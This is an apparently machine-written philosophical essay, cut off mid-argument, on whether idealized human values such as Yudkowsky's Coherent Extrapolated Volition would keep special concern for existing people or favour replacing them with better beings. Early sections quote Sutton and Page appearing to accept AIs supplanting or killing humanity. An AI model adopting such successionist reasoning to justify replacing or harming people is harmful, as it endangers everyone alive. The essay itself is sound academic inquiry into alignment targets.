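# Would idealized human values keep a special attachment to existing humans?

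## The question and the argument for dropping the attachment

People often want things for bad reasons, like false beliefs about what they are choosing, hasty thinking, or an impulse they would rather not have. Moral philosophers have long looked beyond what people want now to what they would want under better conditions, such as full information and more time to think. A procedure for getting from actual values to these corrected ones is an *idealization*, and the resulting values are *extrapolated values*. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied this idea to humanity as a whole. Under his proposal (CEV), a superintelligent machine would act on what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

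Idealization would presumably preserve some human values and remove others, and it is not obvious whether people's special concern for those already alive would survive. Parents care about their particular child, not whichever child would turn out best, and many people feel something similar but weaker about everyone now living. *Attachment to existing people* is concern for the particular people now alive, beyond concern for their good qualities or experiences. If this attachment survives idealization, a future that follows the idealized values has a place for present people. Otherwise, those values might favor replacing them with better beings.

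### The replacement case

Suppose an agent could painlessly replace everyone now alive with beings who would love, create, learn and play more fully than present humans do. Nobody would know beforehand, and nobody would be left to grieve, because the agent would replace everyone at once. The newcomers would be *better realizers of value*, meaning beings whose existence contains more of what we value, by our own standards, than a present human's does with the same resources. Should the agent go ahead?

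The stipulations remove easy reasons to say no, such as pain, fear, bereavement and the worry that art or friendship would vanish from the world. The remaining reason is that the people who exist now would be gone.

Most people today would probably refuse, though the evidence is indirect. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a set of studies of moral judgments about human extinction, found that lay people want humanity to prevent it. One experiment recruited 1,301 participants and asked those in the control condition to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. No better beings come afterwards in any of them, so the ranking cannot separate concern about losing existing people from concern about losing a future.

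The forum post *why i am not a successionist* states the refusal more directly (successionists favor handing the future to AI successors). Its author concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans, and bases the refusal on partiality instead. The author would not sterilize or kill family members to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and applies the same preference to humankind.

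Some prominent people lean the other way. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, on the book website If Anyone Builds It, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who imagined AIs killing everyone and asked, "is it so bad?" It also cites a newspaper report that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the piece, think such views are rare and write that most people do not want a rogue superintelligence to kill them, their families or their friends.

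People have all of these reactions now, before any idealization. A commenter on the forum post thought it plausible that most humans would accept some kind of successionism after reflection, and might even come to see deliberately creating an unenhanced human as child abuse. Yudkowsky is certain that something about a good far future would horrify us, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800, when even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Horror at replacement could be a prejudice of that sort, or it could be a sound value that no amount of reflection would change.

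### What idealization does

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man named Fred, who faces two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A gives him what he asked for but does not help him. Fred will predictably be disappointed and wish he had chosen B. He wanted box A only as a means to the diamond, and he would have picked B if he had known where the diamond was. In this sense Fred's *volition* is for B, although his decision is for A.

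The example is easy because a single belief changes while Fred's goal stays the same. Replacement may be different, since there may be no fact, like the contents of a box, that would lead a mother to prefer a different child to her own if she learned it. An idealization that removed her attachment would have to change what she cares about or show that the attachment had always depended on a mistaken belief. Yudkowsky allows for large changes and grades them by *distance*. An extrapolation is short if Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation, medium if he would need long education and argument before the result became obvious to him, and long if his present self would find it incomprehensible.

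CEV extends the treatment of Fred to everyone. Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, in what he calls poetic terms, as our wish under a string of conditions:

- "if we knew more": the extrapolation corrects false beliefs and fills gaps in knowledge, as with the diamond.
- "thought faster": it adds thinking time and thinking power. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simpler method.
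- "were more the people we wished we were": Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, yet he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would repudiate the decision, so the killing is no part of his volition.
- "had grown up farther together": people shape one another, so the extrapolation includes their interaction and does not picture each of them maturing alone in a padded cell.
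- "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": where humanity's later choices are unpredictable, the machine leaves the options open.
- "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": the machine acts where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and the strength of a wish counts as well as the number of people who have it.
- "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": only those desires count that the person would want to count.
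- "interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the procedure may rewrite or replace itself.

The conditions most relevant to attachment are those about the people we wish we were and about which desires we want to count. A woman who is ashamed of a racist reflex would want it gone, but it is much less clear that she would want to lose her love for her daughter, or want the procedure to ignore it.

A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes the better conditions as knowing everything the AI knows, considering all the arguments at the AI's speed, and having perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It suggests that nearly all extrapolated humans might agree that they do not want to end up as paperclips. We could infer little about replacement from that agreement, because people could object to a universe of paperclips either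 for the loss of present people or for the loss of everything else they value. In the replacement case, they could object only to the loss of present people.

### Agent-relative and agent-neutral concern

Philosophers who write about partiality rely on a distinction between two kinds of reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates with a phone call. Someone has a reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. The principle behind the reason could take either of these forms, where *p* is any person and *A* any action:

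- If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

Under the "someone" principle, the reason to call is *agent-neutral* because it doesn't matter that the person called is a friend. Calling a stranger would do as well if it cheered them up as much. Under the "friend" principle, the reason is *agent-relative* because its condition refers to the person who has the reason. Derek Parfit, who introduced both terms, distinguished them by the aims a theory gives people. An agent-neutral theory gives everyone common aims, while an agent-relative theory gives different people different aims. Concerns can be classified the same way, so concern for "my child" is agent-relative and concern for "children" is agent-neutral.

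Attachment to existing people can be agent-relative or agent-neutral. A mother's concern for Ana as her daughter is agent-relative. But someone might also care that Ana, this particular living woman, should not die, whatever their relationship to her. That concern is agent-neutral because it does not refer to the person who has it, so strangers could share it and would then have the same aim. It is still concern for a particular person, though, and replacing Ana with something that realizes value better would not satisfy it.

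### Four things that might survive reflection

"Human values would survive" can mean several things. Yudkowsky lists three things that a badly chosen starting point for a superintelligence could ruin: the humans now living, the future of humankind, and humane nature, by which he means what we, being human, wish we were. He also says that CEV takes into account the wishes of people now alive, including their wish to live. For the replacement case, it helps to distinguish values with human content, the human species, the particular people now alive, and each person's own wish to go on living.

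Values with human content include love, laughter, fairness and mischief, which a mind with a different psychology might lack. Yudkowsky worries a great deal about losing them. He argues that human psychology contains hundreds of drives and that a machine serving only ten would violate the rest. But the successors in the replacement case realize these values better than present humans do. A machine could therefore preserve everything humans enjoy and admire without keeping any humans alive. It would have to keep people only if the values it preserved also included attachment to them, or some other value that forbids replacing them.

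The human species could survive without its present members, or end without cutting their lives short. If everyone died tonight and machines raised new humans from stored embryos, the species would continue, but every living person would be gone. The philosopher Derek Shiller recommends the reverse in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He thinks humanity should engineer its own extinction once it can create artificial beings with much better lives, but through generational replacement or a slow petering out, without force or suicides. Someone attached only to the people now alive might have little objection to this. *why i am not a successionist* would oppose it, but accepts a very gradual improvement of humanity if descent is continuous and the generations endorse it, which looks more like loyalty to a lineage than to a biological type.

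The wish to go on living also differs from attachment to existing people. The wish concerns one's own future, while attachment can be to anyone. A man may love a dying friend who no longer wants to live, and a recluse nobody cares about may want very much to live. Reflection could also change one without changing the other. People might lose their fear of death after thinking it through and still find one another irreplaceable. Or each might keep the wish to live but come to see everyone else as replaceable, and then nobody's extrapolated values would include a special reason to save anyone else.

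### Sources of values and objects of concern

Existing people are also CEV's *extrapolation base*, the set of individuals whose values it idealizes. Starting from their values does not guarantee that the idealized values will protect them.

Arbital's discussion of other mammals shows that a creature can be an object of concern without being a source of the extrapolated values. The proposal leaves other mammals out of the base partly because extrapolated humans will protect animals anyway if that is what they would want on reflection. Arbital's case for including all living humans is largely about fairness and coordination: "the people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that everyone in the current political process can settle on, and ignoring the wishes of powerless living people would be the act of a jerk. These are reasons to give people a say, but having a say does not guarantee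 that the outcome will favor keeping them. Arbital adds that small children and uncontacted tribes belong in the base partly because they will be present in the future that the machine shapes, but the replacement case puts their presence in doubt.

Both roles appear in Yudkowsky's essay. He writes that the trillions of possible future lives might seem to outweigh the six billion people then living, "but we six billion carry the seed complexity." That is a reason to protect people as a source of values, and it would no longer apply once a machine had an accurate record of those values. But he also says that he values his "friends and fellows" and their lives and liberties, which no record could replace.

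### The replacement argument

*Replacement* means ending existing people's lives, or letting them end, so that better realizers of value can take their place. The case that extrapolated values would endorse it has four premises:

1. Special concern for existing people rests on no feature that better realizers of value would lack, apart from being the ones who exist.
2. A concern of that kind is arbitrary.
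3. Idealization removes arbitrary concerns.
4. Without this concern, our remaining values rank replacement above keeping existing people.

If all four are true, extrapolated values support replacement. Shiller comes close to the first two when he calls attachment to our own species understandable but doubts that "any weighty justification" exists for it. The argument here extends his doubt from attachment to the species to attachment to individual people.

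A little notation shows how the premises divide the work. Let the worth of a future *x*, by a person's own values, be

*U*(*x*) = *V*(*x*) + *a* · *E*(*x*)

where *V* covers everything apart from attachment, *E* is the number of people now alive who live on in that future, and *a* is the weight of the attachment. (Yudkowsky warns that human psychology does not really run on utility functions, and the formula is only a sketch.) Write *K* for the future that keeps existing people and *R* for the one that replaces them, so that *E*(*R*) is zero. The person refuses replacement as long as *a* · *E*(*K*) is larger than *V*(*R*) − *V*(*K*), the gain in everything else. Premises 1 to 3 together set *a* to zero, and premise 4 makes the gain positive. After that any gain is enough, however small. There is also a middle possibility, in which reflection shrinks *a* without erasing it and the verdict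 turns on how much the successors would add.

Someone who denies premise 1 has to name something that existing people have and no newcomer could, such as a history already shared with those who care about them. Denying premise 2 means holding that being this particular person, who already exists, can itself be a good enough reason for concern. Denying premise 3 means holding that a fully informed and clear-headed person could keep a concern for which there is no further reason. Denying premise 4 means holding that other values, including respect for people's wish to go on living, already count against replacement strongly enough to rule it out.

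## What different ways of idealizing values do to personal attachments

According to premise 3 of the replacement argument, idealization removes arbitrary concerns. Philosophers have proposed many idealizations for different purposes, and the premise could be true of some and false of others. We can test them all on one desire. A mother, Ruth, wants her son Tom to live, although she knows that another child, given Tom's place and the same resources, would be happier, kinder and more talented.

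Some idealizations remove Ruth's wish by definition. Premise 3 is then true of them, but we learn nothing about what Ruth would conclude if she thought harder. Other idealizations put Ruth through a process, such as learning facts or hearing arguments. For these, Premise 3 is a prediction about what she would wish at the end, and it could be wrong.

### An observer with no particular interests

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), perhaps the best-known defense of the *ideal observer* theory of ethics, defines the observer as having no personal attachments. Jason Kawall's *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) explains that on such a theory, an action is right because an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows all the relevant nonmoral facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002),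 it is also dispassionate, meaning it feels no emotions, and disinterested, meaning it is "entirely lacking in particular interests".

Firth calls someone's interest in a thing "particular" if they want it for a property that we could define only by using a proper name, such as "Tom", or a word like "I", "here", "now" or "this", whose reference depends on who uses it and when. Ruth's wish is particular whether she puts it as "my son should live" or "Tom should live", but an interest in children's survival is not. The observer could take an interest in a boy with exactly Tom's freckles, jokes and temper, but a perfect duplicate of Tom would satisfy that interest equally well.

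This excludes some agent-neutral concerns as well as agent-relative ones. For example, a stranger might want Tom to live only because he is Tom, and Firth's observer could not share that agent-neutral concern. The observer also could not have a basic concern for "the people alive now", because of the word "now". In the notation of the replacement argument, Firth's definition sets *a*, the weight of the attachment, to zero before the observer has considered anything.

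It doesn't follow that the observer would approve of replacing Tom. Kawall quotes the philosopher Cynthia Stark, who points out that Firth never tells people to reason like the observer. Firth holds only that true moral principles are those the observer would ratify. The principle "Parents should take special care of their own children" contains no names, and an observer with no favorites might ratify it because children do well when parents follow it. That would justify Ruth's devotion but give Tom little protection from being replaced, because the newcomers could have equally devoted parents.

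A principle such as "nobody should kill a living person to make room for a better one" would protect him more. It also contains no proper names, and it covers whoever is alive at any given time. Firth's definition leaves open whether the observer would accept this principle. So even the most impartial of these schemes does not by itself lead to replacement, though it rules out attachment to particular people as a basic reason against replacement.

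Critics have asked why anyone should defer to such a being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy poses a dilemma about whether to define the observer as loyal to its country or as above loyalty. People with other allegiances have no reason to follow a loyal observer, but it is hard to see how one above loyalty could be an example to anyone. Ruth could likewise accept that a being with no attachments would not be attached to Tom, but deny that she can learn anything about her own values from this.

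### Full information

Richard Brandt endorsed the ideal observer theory early in his career but had become one of its critics by 1979, when he published *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. That book tests desires through a process Brandt called *cognitive psychotherapy*, which starts from what the person already wants. The person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible, and at times when they could affect the desire. Other people may not use praise, blame, prestige or rewards to influence the process. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade.

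Brandt thought that many desires come from early conditioning and that exposure to facts can undo them. For example, a man who grew up hungry might hoard money long after he has enough, and stop once he has dwelt enough on how little he needs. Ruth could dwell on the facts that Tom is an ordinary boy, that another child would enjoy life more, and that she would have loved any baby the midwife had handed her, but most parents already know such things and love their children anyway. Other relevant facts, such as what Tom's death would be like for him, would probably strengthen her wish.

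If so, the wish passes Brandt's test. Brandt accepted that a desire counts as rational if no amount of fact and logic could extinguish it, even if the person can offer no further reason for it. On his test, premise 3 is false of any arbitrary desire that is stubborn enough. Some readers will think this test is too weak, since a racist's aversion might be just as stubborn as a mother's love. They would need another way to tell the two apart, because Brandt's procedure checks only whether a desire survives facts and logic.

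Peter Railton's version adds an adviser, who is the same person with full information. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) uses an example to explain why philosophers wanted one. Someone who plans to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but would not want to if fully informed, because they would already know. Railton therefore asked what the informed person would want their uninformed self to want. He defined a man's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

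Ruth's adviser is Ruth with more knowledge and better logic. Nothing in that description removes her love for Tom, so the adviser probably wants him to live too. But Railton's formula defines what is good for Ruth, and her adviser might want her to go on loving Tom because a life with that love is better for her. That is a reason to protect her love, and only indirectly a reason to protect him. If his death were certain, the adviser might even hope that she would stop caring about him.

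Railton had a separate standard for moral rightness, in which the informed judge counts the interests of everyone affected equally. He stipulated this impartiality, and it played no part in his account of a person's good. The replacement argument is about the values people would have if they were better informed, so it works only if Ruth's adviser would turn against Tom. The moral standard's impartiality doesn't show that this would happen.

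### Convergence and reflective equilibrium

Michael Smith comes closer to premise 3 in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He holds that what we have reason to do depends on what we would want if we were fully rational. Being fully rational involves having the relevant true beliefs, having no false ones, and working our desires into a unified set that we can justify. He also holds that fully rational people would converge on wanting the same things done in the same circumstances. Without convergence, he argues, a person's reasons would depend on whatever desires they happened to start with, and this arbitrariness would tend to undermine the authority of those reasons.

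Smith's requirement that rational people converge could be compatible with Ruth's attachment to Tom, even though she loves him because of a long series of accidents. Being Tom's mother is one of her circumstances, and rational people could all agree that a parent in her position should protect her own child. They would then have converged even though their aims differed, since Ruth would protect Tom and another mother would protect someone else. The requirement conflicts with Ruth's wish only if a rational stranger, asked what to do in her place, would see no reason to prefer Tom to a better child.

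Suppose some rational strangers would prefer Tom and others would not, and no argument could make them agree. On Smith's view, Ruth would then have no reason to keep Tom, but also no reason to replace him, since either reason would require convergence. A replacement argument based on Smith's view therefore has to show that all rational people would converge on preferring the better child.

*Reflective equilibrium*, a term the political philosopher John Rawls made famous, is less demanding. A person compares her judgments about cases with her general principles and revises both until they fit. Ruth might find that she accepts the principle "always prefer the better outcome" but also judges that she must not let anyone replace Tom. She could give up the judgment or limit the principle. The definition doesn't specify which, and she may well be more confident in her judgment about Tom than in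 any principle.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, describe a similar process for preferences, in which particular preferences and general policies about what to prefer shape each other. They expect the resulting values to be less accidental than present ones, and perhaps simpler. For example, they suggest that someone might drop a demand for regular ice cream if they could choose their preferences and were no longer bound by natural selection and culture.

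That expectation is a mild form of premise 3, but the ice cream example makes it look easier to accept than it is. Few people would mind losing their taste for ice cream if they still enjoyed food, but Ruth would mind losing Tom a great deal. Simplicity doesn't clearly count against keeping her attachment either. A list of billions of separate attachments would be long, but a short policy such as "people may keep those they love" would cover them all.

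### One person's extrapolated volition

CEV is a proposal about humanity but begins with individuals. More knowledge would affect Ruth much as Brandt's treatment does, and more arguments would push her toward some reflective equilibrium. Greater self-control is different because, as Arbital acknowledges, it raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others.

Yudkowsky's clause about being "more the people we wished we were" gives part of an answer. His example was Fred, whose decision to murder Steve is not part of his volition because he hopes to outgrow the hatred behind it. Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts other people, and one would have to look inside his mind to see that this is a rationalization. Fred's hope also rests on a strange belief, since he wants to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody.

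Yudkowsky then checks whether this hope is robust. Fred will one day learn that celestial beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred will still grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky calls the verdict against the murder a medium-distance extrapolation.

Fred's *second-order desire*, meaning his desire about his own desires, decides the case. Muehlhauser and Helm give three more examples. Mary wants cake and wishes she didn't. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. Ryan lost his sexual desire for his wife after a brain injury and wishes he had it back.

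Ryan's case is the closest to Ruth's. His second-order desire supports an attachment to one particular person, and making him more like the man he wishes he were would restore that attachment. Ruth probably wishes to be more patient with Tom and perhaps to love him less possessively, but she doesn't wish to stop caring whether he lives, so extrapolation would strengthen her love. Another mother, Judith, loves her son just as much but is a strict utilitarian who sees her favoritism as a weakness she hopes to outgrow. Extrapolation might remove her preference for him, as it removed Fred's hatred.

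So for CEV, premise 3 depends on whether people wish they were impartial or loyal to those they love. Common opinion gives some support to loyalty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people commonly regard loyalty to family and community as a virtue, and would think a parent highly eccentric, if not monstrous, for regarding a child as merely one among millions. Many people also wish they did more for strangers, but someone can want to care more about strangers without wanting to care less about their own children.

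The clause that lets a person say which of their desires should count gives loyalty a further advantage, because the procedure applies it before working out the person's volition. Ruth could insist at that point that her love for Tom be included, though Judith could ask for hers to be left out.

Some people are also like both women at different times. Yudkowsky has two measures for such cases besides distance. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated volition is. For example, someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nothing we can learn now would tell us whether they will. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain indignantly if not offered one.

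If a woman could equally well become either of two kinds of person, her volition has a lot of spread, meaning it is hard to predict. Yudkowsky notes that uncertainty about what kind of person to become can affect millions of other decisions. A mother's volition is muddled, or self-contradictory, if she would be horrified to see a better child replace her son but ashamed to have prevented it.

Suppose the procedure predicts, at a very long distance, that Ruth would come to favor replacement for reasons she can't now understand. Yudkowsky would not simply act on this. He thinks distance should weaken a prediction much faster as a reason to do something than as a reason to prevent something. He imagines that our remote future selves will probably value cheesecake hugely for some incomprehensible reason. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason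 to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Killing Tom to make room for someone better requires action, so a remote and baffling endorsement of it would carry little weight under the rule. The rule protects him less if replacement means letting him die of old age, because keeping him alive would then require action.

### Whether an idealized self would value ordinary lives

If Ruth knew more, she might still love Tom but think that lives like his are hardly worth living. David Sobel (1994) raised a similar problem for what Connie Rosati (1995) named *ideal advisor* theories, in which a person's good is whatever an ideal version of them would advise. Sobel argued that an advisor who had experienced perfection might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

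Muehlhauser and Williamson illustrate the objection with the example of an accident that causes severe mental damage. We might think life after such an accident would not be worth living because it would be so much worse than our lives now, even if it would still contain plenty of good. An ideal self could make the same mistake about our current lives. They think the objection applies to *personal CEV*, the extrapolation of one person's volition, which might endorse killing that person.

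Rosati went further, questioning whether a person who had changed enough to appreciate every life open to her would still have any authority over the person she had been.

If Sobel is right, an idealization could reach something like the replacement verdict without finding any attachment arbitrary. The ideal Ruth would look at Tom's life, and her own, and see mostly what they lacked. But this may reflect a defect in how she compares lives. Muehlhauser and Helm note that the brain seems to encode value relative to a changing reference point, and that people usually feel a loss more sharply than an equal gain. An adviser who keeps this habit and measures from its own exalted position will experience every ordinary life as an enormous loss. If we corrected the habit and the adviser accurately understood how Tom experiences his days, it could judge his life by what is in it.

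Muehlhauser and Williamson offer two replies of their own. One is that personal CEV is less ambitious than an ideal advisor theory. Sobel criticized definitions of a person's good, which must be right in every case. Personal CEV is a way for a machine to find out what someone values, and it can be useful without being perfect.

Their other reply replaces the single adviser with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The machine simulates versions of a person extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and some of these versions vote and trade with one another. This addresses another of Sobel's objections, that a person's idealized selves at different times would give conflicting advice. It also avoids his worry that an adviser who must live through every possible life, with amnesia in between, might go mad when all the memories return.

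Muehlhauser and Williamson admit it is less clear how a parliament would handle the "better off dead" objection. If every member has risen far above ordinary life, they may all look down on it. Including some members closer to ordinary life would be safer for Tom, but then whoever chooses the members would influence the verdict.

### Many idealizations and no privileged one

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues that this kind of choice is unavoidable. He criticizes the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. He points out that there are many ways to idealize someone, and that they may lead to different values. He looks in three places for a privileged way to idealize and does not find one.

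We might try to choose a procedure without consulting the person's attitudes. The obvious candidate is full information, since someone who has it lacks no relevant facts. But a being with full information would be more like a mind with a galaxy-sized brain than a well-read human. Carlsmith calls his own version "galaxy Joe" and imagines it recommending a world of intricate light patterns, which realize concepts he can't grasp, over a world of happy puppies. A galaxy Ruth might similarly recommend replacing Tom. Ruth would have to decide whether this being had seen something precious or was no longer someone whose opinion mattered to her.

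The order of learning could matter too. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists into egoists. Reading it could be an insight or a kind of brainwashing, and the facts don't determine which. Other novels could just as well turn loving parents into strict utilitarians or reverse that change.

We might instead choose the procedure based on the person's present attitudes, as Yudkowsky does when he appeals to the people we wish we were. Carlsmith asks why second-order desires should take priority. If Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't, both are desires, and we need some further reason to favor the second. Likewise, Judith wants to be impartial but also loves her son. If she saw that her favored procedure would lead to his death, she could decide that something is wrong with the procedure.

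The last option is to use whatever procedure an idealized self would choose. This is circular unless we already know how to idealize, and many procedures would produce a self who endorses them. For example, someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could well see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

Carlsmith also considers a test that seems suited to catching arbitrary attachments. We might distrust any process of persuasion that would have worked whatever its content, such as listening to a speaker who could convince us of anything. Love of family is partly like this, because a child raised in another family would have loved that one. But we usually distrust such processes because they don't track the truth, and on the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no independent truth about value to track. Ruth can admit that she would have loved another baby and still ask why this should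 make her give up Tom.

This does not make all idealizations equally good. Carlsmith doubts that many of his plausible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, and he can treat what nearly all of them agree on as good advice. Some disagreement is also harmless. Horne (2022) describes a morning when he could work, read a novel, go for a run or call his family, and is untroubled that there may be no fact about which he should do. Disagreement about replacement is more serious, because if Ruth's idealized selves disagreed about Tom, following the wrong ones would be irreversible. Some disagreement seems likely, since even the standard philosophical schemes treat her wish so differently.

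### Imposed and discovered impartiality

Firth's observer and Railton's moral standard are impartial by definition. Brandt's therapy, Railton's adviser, reflective equilibrium and personal CEV start from someone like Ruth, and lead to impartiality only if she gives up her special concern for Tom in the process. Smith's convergence doesn't guarantee impartiality either, since rational people might converge on loyalty.

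It is easy to confuse imposing impartiality on someone with discovering that she values it. Many descriptions of an ideal self include freedom from bias, and Carlsmith asks what could count as an evaluative bias if there is no evaluative truth to be biased against. Someone who counts favoritism toward one's own children as a bias has imposed impartiality on Ruth, even if the rest of the procedure looks like open-ended reflection. We could check for this by removing that condition and running the procedure again. If Ruth still gives up Tom, because of facts and arguments she recognizes as good, she has discovered something about her values.

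The replacement argument depends on a discovery of this sort. If a procedure imposes impartiality, it ignores Tom only because it was designed to. Premise 3 holds for Ruth's own reflection only if the charge that her love is arbitrary would move her, and she may reply that loving a particular person never needed a further reason.

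## Valuing particular people, and whether this is a bias toward what exists

People do give reasons for loving someone. Ruth might say she loves Tom for his jokes, his stubbornness and the way he looks after his sister. Other children have these qualities too, some to a greater degree. If the qualities are her reasons, she seems to have a stronger reason to love a funnier and kinder child, and to exchange Tom for that child if she could. Philosophers call this the *trading-up problem*, and the replacement case raises the same problem for humanity as a whole.

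A good answer would either name something a substitute would lack, which would defeat premise 1 of the replacement argument, or show that the attachment is not arbitrary, which would defeat premise 2. Philosophers developed the best-known answers with lovers, friends and parents in mind, but most people now alive are strangers to any one of us. An answer that works only for loved ones would give Ruth no reason of her own to object if almost everyone else were replaced.

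### Four answers to the trading-up problem

Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that we may come to love someone because of her characteristics, but the love is for her and does not transfer to somebody who scores higher on them. His later essay "Love's Bond" (1989) explains why. Romantic partners form what he calls a *we*. Each partner's well-being comes to depend on the other's, they make some decisions only together, and each sees the couple as part of who they are. Someone still looking for a partner can sensibly compare candidates, but once the *we* exists, replacing one's partner with a better one would destroy part of oneself.

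Nobody forms a *we* of this kind with a stranger. A person might identify with humanity as a whole, but a large group can outlive all its members, as nations do. Loyalty to the group would be a reason not to end it abruptly, but a much weaker reason not to replace its members one by one.

Harry Frankfurt argues in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) that we value people because we love them, rather than the other way around. A child is precious to his mother because she loves him. On this account, Ruth's love never depended on Tom's qualities, so she has no reason to switch to someone with better ones. This is close to her reply that loving a particular person needs no further reason. But Frankfurt contrasts love with charity. Someone devoted to helping the poor may not mind which poor people they help, and most people's concern for distant strangers looks more like charity than love. A stranger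 is then irreplaceable only to those who love him, and a recluse nobody else loves is irreplaceable at most to himself.

Niko Kolodny's "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003) comes closest to directly denying premise 1. Ruth's reason for loving Tom is that he is her son and she has brought him up. Another child, however charming, would lack that relationship with her, and so would a perfect copy of Tom. Strangers lack it too, and Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in "Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement", point out that merely belonging to the same species does not seem to be a valuable relationship.

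Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu try to fill the gap with an idea from Thomas Hurka, who thinks partiality depends on how much people have interacted and how much good their shared history has produced. The history that former SS comrades share was evil, so it justifies no loyalty. Fellow citizens have mostly never met, but they may have built something good together, such as a national health service, which Hurka thinks justifies a weaker partiality. Pugh and colleagues suggest that humans likewise share a history in which they developed reason, science and art. This gives strangers some claim on one another, but it is an uneven basis for protecting individuals, because most of the people who made that history are dead and a newborn has contributed nothing to it.

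David Velleman's answer, in "Love as a Moral Emotion" (1999), applies best to strangers, because he thinks every stranger has the same value that Ruth sees in Tom. He borrows Kant's distinction between price and dignity. We can exchange a thing that has a price for an equivalent, but a thing with dignity has no equivalent, and the right response is to appreciate it without comparing it to anything. All persons have dignity because of their rational nature. We love only a few of them because only a few look, talk and move in ways that make us drop our emotional defenses and see their value vividly.

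The newcomers in the replacement case would also be persons with the same dignity, so Velleman has not named a feature they would lack. Instead, he rejects the comparison that makes replacing people with better ones look attractive. If it is a mistake to rank persons as better and worse bearers of value, the newcomers' superiority is no reason to exchange anyone for them. What dignity requires is less clear when people would die of old age anyway, since we might fully respect someone and still let her life end.

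### Cohen on keeping what exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen applied the refusal to trade up to valuable things in general, not only to persons. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value". On this view, called *conservatism about value*, an existing valuable thing gives us reason to keep it even when a better one could take its place. The view has little to do with conservative politics, and Cohen himself was a Marxist.

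Cohen describes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value in it. A thing has *personal value* for someone because of its special relation to them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, give the example of a bride who would not exchange her wedding dress for a finer one. *Particular value* requires no such relation. Cohen thinks that if an existing thing is valuable in itself, everyone should cherish it as the particular thing it is.

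One of Cohen's examples is a fine statue that someone could destroy to make a somewhat better one. He says anyone who did so happily would treat the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". Another is All Souls, his Oxford college. He thinks it should not be made better at promoting research if that would destroy its identity, though it can change in other ways and remain what it is. He also imagines a man who gradually replaces his defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. Cohen finds this ghastly and expects most people to agree.

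Cohen thinks *a*, the weight of the attachment in the replacement argument, is above zero, but he never states how much extra value would justify a replacement. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes an early draft in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to weigh this truth against others that conflict with it. According to Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, he accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh the reason to keep what exists, though we should still lament the loss, and he held that justice always comes first. His view therefore rules out replacing people for a small gain but leaves open whether a vast gain would be enough.

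The view covers persons. Cohen gives two reasons to preserve human beings: they exhibit a certain form of value, and "they are us". He was mostly thinking of genetic changes to human nature. He would not want to remove all our bad traits, even envy, because they belong to the package we cherish. But Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu observe that what exists is particular humans, not an abstract humanity, and conclude that Cohen's view favors extending existing lives over replacing people with a new generation. Particular value would protect strangers as well as friends.

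### Concern for a person's own sake

Cohen's principle needs an explanation, however, because we do not always have a reason to preserve something that exists and is valuable. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, gives the example of a pleasant sensation. It exists and is good in itself, but we would have no reason to keep it if a slightly more pleasant one could replace it. We also have no reason to preserve a sandcastle forever. If Tom is different, it must be because of something about him other than his existence and value.

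Nebel's explanation is that Tom is worth caring about for his own sake, whereas a pleasure is worth caring about for the sake of whoever feels it. The argument runs as follows:

1. If someone is worth caring about for his own sake, we have reason to want things to go well for him.
2. If his future would be good, living on is better for him than dying, because his life as a whole then goes better.
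3. We therefore have a reason, for his sake, to preserve him.
4. Many philosophers hold that coming into existence cannot be better for someone than never existing. If they are right, we have no matching reason, for a newcomer's sake, to create her.

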